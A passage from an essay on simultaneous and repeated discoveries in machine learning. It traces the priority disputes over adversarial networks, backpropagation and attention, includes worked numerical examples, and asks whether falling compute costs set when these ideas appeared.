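| Rectified flow; stochastic interpolants; flow matching | 7 September, 30 September and 6 October 2022 | 29 days | Training a network to predict velocities | 2020 work on diffusion models |
| Speculative decoding; speculative sampling | 30 November 2022; 2 February 2023 | 64 days | The rule for accepting and replacing tokens | 2018 method for checking several tokens together |
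| DeepSeek-R1; Kimi k1.5 | Both 20 January 2025 | 0 days | Grades for final answers, compared with a group average | OpenAI's o1, September 2024 |

These are gaps between publications. The gaps between the discoveries may have been longer, because groups that had the same idea months apart can submit their papers for the same conference deadline. Both papers on the Gumbel method went to the International Conference on Learning Representations, whose deadline was 4 November 2016. The three papers of autumn 2022 went to the same conference, with a deadline of 28 September.

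All of these cases have a recent shared source, so none belongs in the class with no contact and only old knowledge in common. They support the limited conclusion that once certain results were public, more than one group could take the next step. Chance may also account for some of the short gaps.

### Adversarial networks and how abstractly to describe an idea

The choice of description matters most in the long dispute over generative adversarial networks, or GANs. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues in Montreal introduced them in June 2014. A GAN consists of two networks. The generator G turns random noise z into a sample, such as a picture. The discriminator D receives either a real picture or a generated one, and outputs its estimate of the probability that the picture is real. Training uses the quantity

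V = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))],

where E means the average, over real pictures x in the first term and over noise z in the second. D's weights change so as to raise V, and G's so as to lower it. In theory, the process ends when the generated pictures follow the same distribution as the real ones and D can do no better than answer ½ every time.

Jürgen Schmidhuber, then at the Technical University of Munich, had described two systems with opposed networks more than twenty years earlier. In the 1990 system, a controller network chooses actions and a model network predicts their results. The model learns to reduce its prediction error, while the controller earns a reward equal to that error. The controller therefore seeks out situations that the model can't yet predict, a behaviour Schmidhuber called artificial curiosity. The other system, predictability minimisation, dates from 1991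 and appeared in a journal in 1992. One network encodes its input as a list of numbers. Predictor networks learn to predict each number from the rest, and the encoder learns to make those predictions fail, so that no number repeats information in the others.

Schmidhuber claims that GANs are a special case of the 1990 system. His full argument, in a 2020 paper, is that the controller's action can be a picture, and the environment can respond with 1 if the picture belongs to a given set and 0 if it doesn't. The model that predicts this response is then a discriminator, and the controller, which is rewarded for the model's errors, is a generator. In *Five Months in Munich*, the blogger akmaier summarises a June 2026 essay in which Schmidhuber repeats the claim and dates the first peer-reviewed paper on such a system to August 1991. akmaier concludes that Goodfellow and colleagues did not invent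 the broad adversarial idea, but gave it a form that others could reproduce and widely adopt.

In the conference version of their 2014 paper, Goodfellow and colleagues gave three differences between GANs and predictability minimisation. Competition is the only thing that drives learning in a GAN, but in the older method it supplements another task. A GAN's generator passes a whole picture to the discriminator, while the older method compares single numbers. Finally, they described a GAN as a game between two players and regarded the older method as the minimisation of one quantity. This third point is weak, because the encoder and the predictors in the older method also push one error measure in opposite directions. The second is stronger, because producing whole pictures is what makes a GAN useful for generating things. They did not discuss the 1990 system, on which Schmidhuber's claim now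 mainly rests.

His translation works only if the model also trains on real pictures, as a GAN's discriminator does. In the 1990 system, the model learns from the results of the controller's own actions. If the controller produces only fake pictures, the right answer is practically always 0, and the model can learn to output 0 whatever the picture. Someone who had read the 1990 report would still have had to think of using the game to imitate a collection of examples, and of mixing those examples into the discriminator's training.

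How many people found "the" idea therefore depends on how much of this the description includes:

| Description of the idea | Works that fit |
|---|---|
| A program learns by competing against a copy of itself or another learning program | Arthur Samuel's draughts program (1959); Schmidhuber's systems (1990 and 1991); GANs (2014) |
| Two networks push the same error measure in opposite directions | Schmidhuber's systems; GANs |
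| A generator learns to fool a judge that is learning to tell its output from real examples | A blog post by Olli Niemitalo (2010); a study of animal behaviour by Wei Li, Melvin Gauci and Roderich Gross (2013); GANs |
| As above, and the generator turns noise into samples and learns from slopes calculated back through the judge | GANs |

Niemitalo never built his system, and Li, Gauci and Gross used an evolutionary search instead of gradients. Under the strict rule for sameness, neither method is the same as the 2014 paper's, but both works are closer to that paper in purpose than the 1990 system is.

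Each description also gives different evidence about the input thesis. If the idea is described as opposed networks (second row), the GAN is a rediscovery after 24 years, and a gap that long is weak evidence about what fixed the date. If the idea is described as a generator and judge (third row), three groups reached it within about four years, as one might expect if the discovery rate was rising. Under the narrowest description, the GAN is a singleton, so there is no other independent discovery to put an upper limit on the counterfactual delay.

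## Backpropagation: found repeatedly over a quarter of a century

Backpropagation has more claimed discoverers than the adversarial network, and their work runs from 1960 to 1986. Some wanted to plan flights, one was tracing rounding errors, and others hoped to model the mind, so the number of discoverers again depends on how we describe the idea. They added an efficient order of calculation to the chain rule, which Leibniz had already written down in 1676. This order is easiest to see in a very small network.

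### One step of training, with numbers

Take a network with one input x, one hidden unit h and one output y:

h = f(w₁x), y = w₂h,

where f replaces negative numbers with zero. Let the input be 2 and the right answer t also be 2, and let the weights start at w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 3. The error is L = ½(y − t)².

In the forward pass, the computer runs the network and gets h = f(0.5 × 2) = 1, then y = 3 × 1 = 3, and finally an error of ½(3 − 2)² = 0.5.

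In the backward pass it starts from the error and works out how fast L changes with each earlier quantity:

1. For the output, ∂L/∂y = y − t = 1.
2. Since y = w₂h, the slope for the second weight is ∂L/∂w₂ = 1 × h = 1.
3. For the same reason, the slope for the hidden unit is ∂L/∂h = 1 × w₂ = 3.
4. The function f leaves positive numbers as they are, so its own slope here is 1, and w₁x rises with w₁ at the rate x = 2. The slope for the first weight is therefore ∂L/∂w₁ = 3 × 1 × 2 = 6.

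Steps 2 to 4 each multiply a slope the computer already has by one or two local slopes. With a step size of 0.01, the new weights are w₁ = 0.5 − 0.06 = 0.44 and w₂ = 3 − 0.01 = 2.99. Running the network again with these weights gives an output of about 2.63 and reduces the error from 0.5 to 0.2.

We can check the slope of 6 without calculus. If we raise w₁ from 0.5 to 0.501 and run the network again, the error rises from 0.5 to about 0.506, an increase six times the change in the weight.

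### Why the backward order matters

That check could also be used to train a network, by changing each weight slightly in turn and measuring the effect on the error. With n weights, a single update would take n + 1 runs of the network. In *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*, Griewank (2012) quotes the optimisation researcher Philip Wolfe, who in 1982 called it a common misconception that a gradient must take this much work. Wolfe put the usual amount at 1.5 times the work of computing the function alone. Griewank derives an upper limit for functions that produce a single number, such as an error. Computing the gradient takes at most a fixed multiple of the work of one evaluation, however many weights there are. The multiple is three if we count only multiplications, and about three for a large network today (six FLOP per weight against two). A network with a million weights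 therefore needs the work of about three runs per update instead of about a million.

Backpropagation saves work by reusing results, as when step 4 used the 3 from step 3 instead of recalculating it. When a hidden unit feeds several later units, the computer adds up their contributions once and reuses the sum in the calculations for earlier layers. Someone who knew the chain rule but applied it separately to every route through the network would soon be stuck, because a network with ten hidden layers of ten units each has ten billion routes from one input to the output.

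The backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass (h in the example), so the computer has to store them or calculate them again. Griewank recalls that storing them was originally a big concern because memory was so limited.

### Flight paths and rounding errors

Control theorists had the backward pass first. Their problem was to choose a series of control settings, such as an aircraft's angle of climb at each stage of a flight, so as to minimise a final cost J. If xₖ is the state of the aircraft at stage k and uₖ is the control setting there, then

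λₖ = λₖ₊₁ × ∂xₖ₊₁/∂xₖ and ∂J/∂uₖ = λₖ₊₁ × ∂xₖ₊₁/∂uₖ,

where λₖ is the rate at which the final cost changes with the state at stage k. The engineer calculates the flight forwards and the λ's backwards. With layers for stages and weights for control settings, this is the calculation in the two-weight network, where λ was 1 for the output and 3 for the hidden unit.

Henry Kelley published such a procedure for flight paths in 1960, and Arthur Bryson published one in 1961 for dividing a resource among successive stages. In 1962 Stuart Dreyfus gave a simpler derivation that used only the chain rule. In *Artificial neural networks, back propagation, and the Kelley-Bryson gradient procedure*, Dreyfus (1990) explained that stringing all the training examples together into one large network makes training it a standard control problem. Engineers still use both vocabularies, and *Physics-enhanced reinforcement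 learning for real-time optimal control of dynamical systems* (2026) includes a proof that the two methods are equivalent.

Schmidhuber (2014), in *Who invented backpropagation?*, notes that these early versions passed derivatives from each stage to the one before it by standard matrix calculations, but did not explicitly handle links that skip a stage or save computation when most of the possible links are missing. He allows that such refinements may have seemed obvious to the researchers. The omissions matter little for a plain network in which each layer feeds only the next.

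Seppo Linnainmaa's version covers any calculation made of smooth steps. He joined the University of Helsinki's first computer science class in 1967, and as a master's student he studied rounding errors. A computer rounds the result of every operation, and he wanted to know how much these errors would affect the final answer. He needed the slope of the final answer with respect to every intermediate result, and he found that one backward sweep through the calculation gives all these slopes. Griewank reports that the idea came to him one afternoon in a Copenhagen park in 1970. His thesis that year included a computer program but was written in Finnish, and he published some of the results in English only in 1976. He never promoted the method as an efficient way to compute gradients, and few people took notice until Griewank telephoned him in the late 1980s.

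Griewank names others who had found it by then. Ostrovskii had used it about five years before Linnainmaa to model chemical processes, and Hachtel and colleagues used a form of it in the 1960s to design electronic circuits. Bert Speelpenning found it in 1980 while trying to make a computer write efficient programs for derivatives. Griewank found it himself in the summer of 1987, after a colleague challenged him to name a function whose gradient takes much more computation than the function itself. Backpropagation had appeared in *Nature* nearly a year earlier. *Differentiable Visual Computing* (2019) calls automatic differentiation, the general technique that includes the backward pass, "perhaps one of the most rediscovered ideas in the scientific literature".

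### Werbos and his committee

Paul Werbos wanted to train neural networks from the start. In a 1993 interview he said he had been trying to express Freud's ideas in mathematics. Freud wrote that emotional energy flows back from an object to whatever is associated with it, and Werbos turned this flow into a rule for calculating derivatives. In about 1971 he proposed the method as a project for a computer course at Harvard. Yu-Chi Ho, a control theorist on his committee, was sceptical and wanted theorems first.

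The committee then told Werbos to find a patron. He approached Stephen Grossberg, who worked on models of the brain, and Grossberg said the work was either wrong or already done. Werbos also tried Marvin Minsky, the leading AI researcher at MIT. The method needs units whose output changes smoothly, but Minsky replied that everybody knew neurons send out ones and zeros. Werbos cut his proposal down to the method alone and made it look as obvious as he could. The committee now agreed it would work, but thought it too trivial for a Harvard doctorate.

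Werbos got his degree in 1974 by applying the method to a statistical model of nationalism that the political scientist Karl Deutsch wanted to fit to data. He also had trouble publishing it. In a 1978 article he announced a way to get all the derivatives in a single sweep, but the appendix explaining how was cut because of a page limit. A later report on a natural gas model, which he wrote at the Department of Energy, was not published until 1988 because its findings were politically awkward. The first detailed application to neural networks that Schmidhuber knows of is in a paper that Werbos presented in 1981 and published in 1982.

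Most of this account comes from Werbos himself, told some twenty years later, but Laveen Kanal, a specialist in pattern recognition, supported one part of it. Kanal remembered an enthusiastic young man lending him the thesis in 1975, and admitted that it soon disappeared under other papers on his desk.

Accounts differ on how much the thesis contained. Schmidhuber argues in *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)* that it lacked the efficient form that Linnainmaa had published. Werbos recalled that he had put the method into a statistics program at MIT while still a student, and that people there had heard of someone who could calculate all the derivatives in one pass. If his recollection is right, he had the efficient form by 1974.

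Werbos's independence is also uncertain. He had studied control theory for his master's degree, and in 1969 Ho had published the textbook *Applied Optimal Control* with Bryson. Bryson had also supervised Ho's doctorate, according to Wikipedia's *Arthur E. Bryson*. Werbos may well have absorbed some of the mathematics without noticing. But Ho, an expert in that mathematics, doubted that the method would work on a neural network.

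### Rumelhart, Hinton and the 1986 paper

David Rumelhart, a psychologist in San Diego, found the method again in 1982 by a different route, starting from Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff's older rule for training a network with a single layer of weights. He also knew that Frank Rosenblatt, who built early neural networks around 1960, had tried to send error signals back through two layers using rules of thumb. Rumelhart extended the Widrow–Hoff rule to several layers by treating the units as linear, and realised only afterwards that he was calculating a gradient.

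Rumelhart told Geoffrey Hinton about backpropagation, and Hinton gave him reasons why it wouldn't work. If all the hidden units start with equal weights, they receive equal changes and never become different. (Starting from random weights solves this.) Training might also stop at a point where every small change makes the error worse, even though much better weights exist elsewhere. Hinton spent more than a year on a rival method, the Boltzmann machine, before he came back to backpropagation in what he called a moment of desperation. None of his students would program it for him, so he did it himself in a weekend. Rumelhart wasn't much keener. At a meeting in 1983 he had slides ready on backpropagation and another method, and chose to talk about the other one.

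David Parker described backpropagation in an MIT report in 1985, and Yann LeCun published an alternative form in France the same year. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) then gave the method its name and the demonstration that made it popular.

Their best-known example was a network that learned two family trees, one English and one Italian, with 12 people each. The input was a person and a relationship, such as "Colin" and "aunt", and the correct output was Colin's aunt. Each of the 24 people had a separate input, so nothing in the input marked anyone as English, old or related to anyone else. After 1,500 training passes through 100 of the 104 facts in the two trees, the network answered the other four correctly.

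They also examined the six hidden units between the inputs and the rest of the network, which had to represent any of the 24 people. After training, one unit mainly distinguished the English from the Italians, another encoded a person's generation, and a third encoded their branch of the family. No one had programmed these features. Hinton later said, in an interview quoted in *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022), that learned representations like these were what interested psychologists and eventually people in AI.

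So the 1986 paper mainly contributed a result about the algorithm, rather than the algorithm itself. Hinton largely agrees. When Schmidhuber objected to an award citation that credited Hinton with inventing backpropagation, Hinton replied that he had never claimed to have invented it. In his reply, printed in Synced's *Who Invented Backpropagation?*, he says that Rumelhart invented the method independently, long after people in other fields, and that he and his coauthors failed to cite earlier inventors because they did not know the history. He does claim to have shown clearly that backpropagation could learn interesting internal representations.

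### Which of these are the same idea

Suppose the idea is the backward pass, which computes the derivatives of one final number with respect to everything before it in a single sweep. Calling the final number an error and some of the inputs weights turns Linnainmaa's version into the 1986 one. In *Backpropagation Through Time*, Werbos defines backpropagation as an exact and efficient way to calculate derivatives in any large system of known, smooth functions, and says that many of its uses have nothing to do with neural networks. By that definition, Linnainmaa had it in 1970. If the idea is instead to train a network with hidden layers this way, none of Kelley, Bryson and Linnainmaa proposed it.

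| Finder | Purpose | Relation to the 1986 method | Evidence on independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelley (1960), Bryson (1961) | Flight paths; dividing resources | Same backward pass, for a chain of stages | Same field and mathematical tradition, so best counted as one finding |
| Dreyfus (1962) | A simpler derivation | Same as Kelley and Bryson | Credits the procedure to Kelley and Bryson |
| Ostrovskii (about 1965, published 1971) | Chemical processes | Same backward pass | Different field; rests on Griewank's account |
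| Linnainmaa (1970) | Rounding errors | Same backward pass, for any smooth calculation | His recollection, and a purpose far from control theory |
| Werbos (about 1971, thesis 1974) | A model of the mind; political forecasting | Same method, applied to networks in detail by 1981–82 | His recollection, weakened by his training in control theory |
| Rumelhart (1982, published 1985–86) | Networks with hidden layers | The 1986 method itself | His and Hinton's statements; he knew Rosenblatt's and Widrow's work |
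| Parker (1985) | Networks with hidden layers | Same method | Contemporaries accepted it as independent |
| LeCun (1985) | Networks with hidden layers | An alternative form | Contemporaries accepted it as independent |

On this evidence, researchers independently discovered the backward pass at least four times and its use to train networks three or four times. Rumelhart said he had not known of Werbos, and counted "at least three and maybe more" independent discoveries.

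The dispute over credit is largely about whether it should go to the general method or to its use in neural networks. Schmidhuber, who does not claim the discovery himself, gives priority to Linnainmaa for the general method, and has complained for years that Hinton and his colleagues leave out their predecessors. The case for Werbos is that he meant the method for neural networks and tried hard to tell people about it, whereas hardly anyone cited Linnainmaa's thesis before the 2010s. Who deserves the credit does not affect the argument that ideas arrive when compute and research effort allow.

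### Did cheap computers set the date?

Schmidhuber told Serious Science that 1980s computers were 10,000 times faster per dollar than those of the 1960s, when backpropagation was invented, and that this was enough for the first experiments on fairly cheap desktop machines. The threshold version of the input thesis would explain the cluster of discoveries between 1982 and 1985 by saying that computing had become cheap enough for such experiments.

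But the family-tree experiment was small, with just under 600 weights in the network. Training took 1,500 passes through 100 facts, or about 5 × 10⁸ operations at six operations per weight for each fact. The IBM 7094, a 1962 mainframe, performed very roughly 100,000 floating-point operations a second, so it could have trained the network in about an hour and a half. Even if this estimate is ten times too low, training would have taken about 15 hours. Helsinki's researchers had access to a 7094 in Copenhagen for their heavy calculations, so in 1970 Linnainmaa was within reach of both the algorithm and a computer that could have run the 1986 demonstration.

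Research takes many runs, because many settings fail, and time on a mainframe was scarce. Minsky said in a later interview that the method typically took 100,000 repetitions and that the computers of 1970 were perhaps too slow and expensive for it. A 10,000-fold fall in price turns an experiment that needs a committee's approval into one that Hinton could do in a weekend. Falling prices make discovery more likely each year, which fits the rate version, but they don't establish a date before which the experiment was impossible.

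Backpropagation is unusually informative because its early versions were neglected. A known discovery normally stops others from making it independently, but almost nobody had heard of the early versions, so people kept rediscovering the method. Among people who wanted to train networks, there was one finder in the eleven years from 1971 to 1981 (Werbos) and three in the next four years (Rumelhart, Parker and LeCun). Taken at face value, the discovery rate rose from about 0.1 a year to about 0.75, and the expected delay from losing a finder fell from about ten years to 16 months. These rates are rough because they rest on only four discoveries. We also cannot tell from them why the rate rose, because computers became cheaper just as more psychologists were turning to neural networks and asking explicitly how to train hidden layers.

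Before that, the main obstacle for people who worked on networks seems to have been the assumption that neurons switch abruptly between two values. Rosenblatt, Widrow and Hoff all used units that behave this way. Such a unit has a slope of zero everywhere except at the jump, where the slope is undefined. If that zero replaces the 1 in step 4 above, the slope for the first weight is zero whatever the error. Smooth units remove the problem and take very little computation, so the missing prerequisite was a simple idea rather than more compute.

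This is also evidence that the discovery did not need exceptional talent. Linnainmaa was a master's student, and Werbos was a doctoral student whose committee found the method trivial. Widrow, one of the most accomplished engineers in the field, spent years trying to train two layers at once, and said afterwards that he and his colleagues "would have given our eye teeth" for something like backpropagation.

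## Attention: three groups in 2014, and an earlier relative

The discoveries of backpropagation were spread over 25 years, and most of the discoverers had never heard of one another. In the case of attention, three groups published versions within seven weeks in the autumn of 2014. Attention lets a network draw on different parts of its input at each step. It is the main operation in the Transformer, the 2017 design behind nearly all of today's large language models.

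### A weighted average that depends on the data

Suppose a network holds each word of a sentence as a vector (a list of numbers) h₁, h₂, …, hₙ. Another vector, the query q, stands for whatever the current step is looking for. Attention combines them in three steps:

1. Give each word a score. A simple choice is the dot product, eⱼ = q·hⱼ, which multiplies matching entries and adds up the results.
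2. Turn the scores into weights with the softmax function, αⱼ = exp(eⱼ) / Σₖ exp(eₖ). The weights are positive and add up to 1.
3. Take the weighted sum, c = Σⱼ αⱼhⱼ.

If three words have the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the query is (2, 1), the scores are 2, 1 and 3. Softmax turns these into weights of 24%, 9% and 67%, so the result is 0.24 × (1, 0) + 0.09 × (0, 1) + 0.67 × (1, 1), or about (0.91, 0.76). If the query changes to (−1, 2), the scores become −1, 2 and 1 and the weights become 4%, 71% and 26%, so the second word now has the most weight instead of the third.

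Unlike the weights in an ordinary layer, which are fixed after training, the α's change with each query and each sentence. All three steps are also smooth, so backpropagation can pass slopes through them, and the network can learn which positions to weight heavily without anyone labelling them.

### Translation in Montreal

Each translation network of early 2014 consisted of two recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and update a vector, called the state, after each item. The first network (the encoder) read the English sentence, and the second (the decoder) wrote the French one using only the encoder's final state. The encoder therefore had to fit every sentence into 1,000 numbers, whether it had five words or 50.

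Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) removed this bottleneck in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*. Their encoder keeps a vector h for every English word, and the decoder applies attention to all of these vectors before it writes each French word. The query is the decoder's current state s. A small network calculates the score as e = v·tanh(Ws + Uh) instead of using a dot product, and training adjusts v, W and U along with the model's other weights.

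They trained networks with and without attention on 348 million words of parallel text and tested them on 3,003 news sentences. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. Moses was the standard statistical translation system of the time.

| System | All sentences | Sentences without unknown words |
|---|---|---|
| Without attention | 17.82 | 26.71 |
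| With attention | 26.75 | 34.16 |
| With attention, trained longer | 28.45 | 36.15 |
| Moses | 33.30 | 35.63 |

The networks could handle only the 30,000 most common words in each language, which is why they do better in the second column. Moses also used 418 million more words of text in one language.

The improvement was greatest on long sentences. In one test sentence, a doctor may admit patients to a hospital "based on his status as a health care worker". The network with attention translated this phrase correctly, but the network without it wrote the French for "based on his state of health".

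The first two networks in the table trained for 108 and 111 hours on the same model of graphics card, so the gain of nearly nine points did not come from more compute. Part of the gain may have come from the new encoder rather than from attention, since the encoder read each sentence backwards as well as forwards.

### A store of facts and a learned computer

In *Memory Networks* (2014), Weston, Chopra and Bordes at Facebook wanted a network that could answer questions from a large store of facts. Their system keeps each statement in a separate slot. When asked "Where is the milk now?", it scores every statement against the question and picks the best match, such as "Joe left the milk". It then searches again using both the question and that statement, and finds "Joe travelled to the office".

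Weston and colleagues' system answered 99.9% of questions correctly on the hardest version of a test with simple made-up stories, against 29.0% for an LSTM, a recurrent network designed to hold information for longer. The comparison favored their system because its training data marked the statements that supported each answer, and they note that an LSTM cannot easily use such labels.

The system needed the labels because it picked a single statement, which, as in the Gumbel-Max trick, leaves no useful gradient to learn from. It had the first step of attention but lacked the softmax and the weighted average, which Sainbayar Sukhbaatar and colleagues, including Weston, added in *End-To-End Memory Networks* (2015). *Working Memory Networks* (2018), a later extension, explains that this change made it possible to train without the labels.

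At DeepMind, Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014), in *Neural Turing Machines*, were after something more ambitious, a network that could learn simple programs such as copying or sorting a list. They gave it a memory of numbered rows and made reading "blurry", so that each read returns a weighted average of all the rows. The weight of row i is

w(i) = exp(β K[k, M(i)]) / Σⱼ exp(β K[k, M(j)]),

where k is the query, M(i) is the row, K measures how similar they are and β controls how sharply the weights favour the best match. The network can also shift its focus to a neighbouring row, whatever that row contains, and it can erase and rewrite rows.

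This formula is the same as the one from Montreal except for the choice of score. Bahdanau and colleagues' general scheme allows any scoring function, so setting it to βK gives the Neural Turing Machine's way of reading by content. Reading is central to both systems, though writing and shifting matter as much in the Neural Turing Machine. By the strict rule for sameness, then, these two groups found the same idea, and Memory Networks contains a relative of it. The softened version of 2015 isn't a third independent discovery, because its authors knew the Montreal paper and described their model as an extension of it.

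### Graves's handwriting model

A year earlier Graves had already built a network that reads through a movable window. *Generating Sequences With Recurrent Neural Networks* (2013) describes a model that turns typed text into handwriting, one pen movement at a time. An average letter takes more than 25 movements, and the model has to keep track of which letter it is writing. At step t it receives a weighted sum of the characters, where the character in position u has the weight

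φ(t, u) = Σₖ αₖ exp(−βₖ(κₖ − u)²).

Each term is a bell-shaped bump centred on position κₖ, and the network computes at each step how far to move the bumps. The weights depend on a character's position, not on which character it is, and the bumps can only move forwards. This suits handwriting, but in translation the order of words often changes ("European Economic Area" becomes "zone économique européenne"). Bahdanau and colleagues call the one-way movement a severe limitation.

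| System | First public | What sets the weights | What it reads out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting model | August 2013 | Position, moving only forwards | Weighted sum of characters |
| Translation model | 1 September 2014 | Match with the query, through softmax | Weighted average of word vectors |
| Memory Networks | 15 October 2014 | Match with the query; only the best counts | One stored statement at a time |
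| Neural Turing Machine | 20 October 2014 | Match with the query, through softmax, plus shifts by position | Weighted average of memory rows |

All three groups in 2014 had access to the handwriting model, recurrent networks, softmax and cheap graphics cards. *Memory Networks Weston et al. 2015* (2016), a blog post on the Facebook paper, concludes that the paper's work and the Neural Turing Machine appear to have been independent, and raises the question of whether the time was right for the idea.

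The evidence for independence from the Montreal paper is weaker. The first version of *Memory Networks* already cites that paper and treats it as a special case, so the Facebook group had read it before publishing. Graves and colleagues name it as a precursor in their December 2014 revision, but we can't tell from the citation when they first read it. Their work was probably independent, because the seven weeks between the two papers was a short time to conceive and test such an elaborate system, and Graves had his own earlier window to build on.

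### Bahdanau's letter

Bahdanau gave his own account in an email to Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, who published it about two years later, in December 2024. Bahdanau had joined Bengio's laboratory as an intern during his master's degree, and he doubted that one vector could hold a whole sentence. His first idea was to use two cursors, one moving through the source sentence and the other through the translation. The computer would sum over all the paths they might take. Cho recognised this as equivalent to Graves's earlier RNN transducer.

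With five weeks of his internship left, Bahdanau found the transducer too hard to program, so he tried moving the two cursors in step, which more or less worked. Then he thought of letting the decoder learn where to put the cursor, partly because he remembered translation exercises at school, in which he looked back and forth between the two texts. He wrote this as a softmax and a weighted average, and it worked on the first attempt. The group hurried to publish because they knew a team at Google was ahead of them, with a model that ran on eight graphics processors while theirs ran on one.

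Graves had also started with transducers. *Generating Sequences With Recurrent Neural Networks* reports that he tried them for handwriting and got discouraging results before he turned to the soft window. Two people thus replaced the same unsuitable model with similar alternatives, which suggests that the problem itself shaped their solutions.

Bahdanau says the Montreal work was independent of both Memory Networks and the Neural Turing Machine, which he considers exactly the same idea reached from a different motive. His paper came first, which supports his account. He is less sure about the handwriting model, and says he may have read that paper after Cho's remark about transducers.

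He also believes that the idea would have come not much later even if he, Graves and the others had not been working on deep learning. He calls it nearly obvious, and thinks it did not come earlier because graphics processors were not yet fast enough for people to feel motivated and take deep learning research seriously.

Hindsight is a better reason than vanity to discount Bahdanau's account, since he has little to gain from playing down his own part. He was writing eight years later, when attention had become a standard component, and familiar ideas tend to look obvious. He also could not observe what would have happened without him. The same letter credits Bengio for pushing the laboratory to be ambitious, Cho for running a large project staffed by students and interns, and Bahdanau himself for creativity and for coding skills from years of programming contests.

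The Neural Turing Machine is stronger evidence than Bahdanau's opinion. If Graves's group was independent, attention would have appeared by 20 October even without anyone in Montreal, a delay of at most seven weeks, though someone would still have had to apply it to translation. But Graves was behind both the second discovery and the handwriting model that preceded the first. If we remove both him and Bahdanau, we know of no other discoverer whose date would limit the delay, and the claim that others would soon have found the idea rests mainly on Bahdanau's judgement.

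His remark about hardware can be roughly checked. The main translation network trained for 111 hours on a card with a peak speed of about 5.2 trillion operations a second. The leading card of late 2006, from the first generation that researchers could easily program for general calculation, reached about 0.35 trillion. At that speed the training would have taken some ten weeks, even if the network had fitted into the older card's much smaller memory. This would have put most people off, but they could have tried attention on a smaller network, such as the handwriting network, which had only 3.7 million weights.

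So slow chips did not make the discovery impossible before 2014, and Bahdanau, whose point is about motivation, doesn't quite say they did. In the formula h = N × p, faster chips raised each researcher's chance p because experiments took less time, and raised the number of researchers N because more people thought the field worth entering. This fits the rate version of the input thesis better than the threshold version.

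### Fast weight programmers

Jürgen Schmidhuber published a close relative of attention in 1991, with a journal article in 1992. In his *fast weight programmer*, a slow network learns by gradient descent to change the weights of a second, fast network while the input is still coming in. At step i the slow network produces two vectors, aᵢ and bᵢ, from the input xᵢ, and the fast weights W and the output y are

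Wᵢ = σ(Wᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ ⊗ bᵢ) and yᵢ = Wᵢxᵢ,

where σ is a fixed function. The outer product a ⊗ b is a table of numbers whose entry in row m and column n is the mth entry of a times the nth entry of b. Adding it to W stores a link between the two vectors. Multiplying W by a vector that resembles b then brings back something that resembles a.

Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, showed how this relates to attention. Call the stored vectors values v and keys k, let q be the query, leave out σ, and use each raw score kⱼ·q as a weight instead of passing it through softmax. Then

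Σⱼ vⱼ(kⱼ·q) = (Σⱼ vⱼ ⊗ kⱼ)q = Wq.

Attention and the fast weight programmer do the same multiplications in a different order. Attention compares the query with every stored item, while the fast weight programmer first adds all the items into one table and then applies the query to it.

The three words from the earlier example can serve as both keys and values. With the query (2, 1), the raw scores are 2, 1 and 3, and the weighted sum is 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) + 3 × (1, 1) = (5, 4). The table W, the sum of the three outer products, has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). Multiplying it by the query gives (2 × 2 + 1 × 1, 1 × 2 + 2 × 1) = (5, 4), the same answer.

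Softmax makes a large difference, however. To select the first word alone, we can use the query (10, −10), which gives scores of 10, −10 and 0. Softmax turns these into a weight of more than 99.99% on the first word. Without softmax, no query gives the first word a nonzero score and both of the others zero. More generally, Schlag and colleagues explain that a table whose keys have d entries can hold at most d links before they interfere with each other. A purely additive rule also cannot correct an outdated link, so they proposed a rule that removes the old value as it writes the new one. In return for these limits, the table never grows, and the work increases in proportion to the length of the text instead of its square. The 1991 version also read the table with the input itself instead of a separate query.

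Schmidhuber has a personal stake in the comparison, but anyone can check the algebra, and his paper with Schlag and Irie states the equivalence only for attention without softmax. The paper also acknowledges even older memories built from outer products, going back to Karl Steinbuch in 1961. Those memories linked given patterns by a fixed rule, whereas the 1991 network learned which vectors to link.

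Under the strict rule, the fast weight programmer and the 2014 mechanism are different ideas, because neither method includes the other as a permitted setting. If we define the idea more loosely as a network that learns to store pairs and retrieve them by similarity, the discoveries are 23 years apart. There is little sign that the earlier work led to the later. The final version of *Memory Networks* lists Schmidhuber's papers of 1992 and 1993 among older memory models, but the Montreal paper cites none of his work on fast weights. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) credits Jimmy Ba and colleagues with pointing out the equivalence to unnormalised attention in 2016.

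This long gap counts against the view that ideas appear as soon as earlier ideas allow. By about 1990 researchers had backpropagation, recurrent networks and softmax, which were all the ideas the 2014 mechanism required. They lacked large data sets and fast hardware, and few of them thought neural translation worth attempting.

### Was the Transformer found only once?

In June 2017 Ashish Vaswani and seven colleagues, most of them at Google, published the Transformer, a translation network with no recurrent part. Three trained matrices turn each word's vector into a query, a key and a value. In a step called self-attention, the network scores each word's query against the keys of all the words in the same sentence, turns the scores into weights with a softmax, and uses the weights to average the values. Several of these "heads" run in parallel, and the network stacks many layers of them,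 with ordinary layers in between. A weighted average ignores word order, so the network also uses numbers that mark each word's position. During training, the computer can process all the words in a sentence at once instead of one after another, an advantage that grows with compute.

Other people had most of these parts by then. For self-attention, Schlag and colleagues cite 2016 papers by Cheng and colleagues and by Parikh and colleagues, and an early 2017 paper by Lin and colleagues. Lin's group also used several sets of attention weights in parallel, on top of a recurrent network. *End-To-End Memory Networks* used separate vectors for matching and for reading out, and repeated the attention step several times. *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020) explains that this network uses softmax weights to compute a weighted sum of memories, then adds the sum to the query before the next round.

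Parikh and colleagues had even dropped the recurrent network, though their model was shallow and was used only to determine whether one sentence follows from another. One of them, Jakob Uszkoreit, went on to co-write the Transformer paper, so this work is a precursor to the Transformer rather than an independent discovery.

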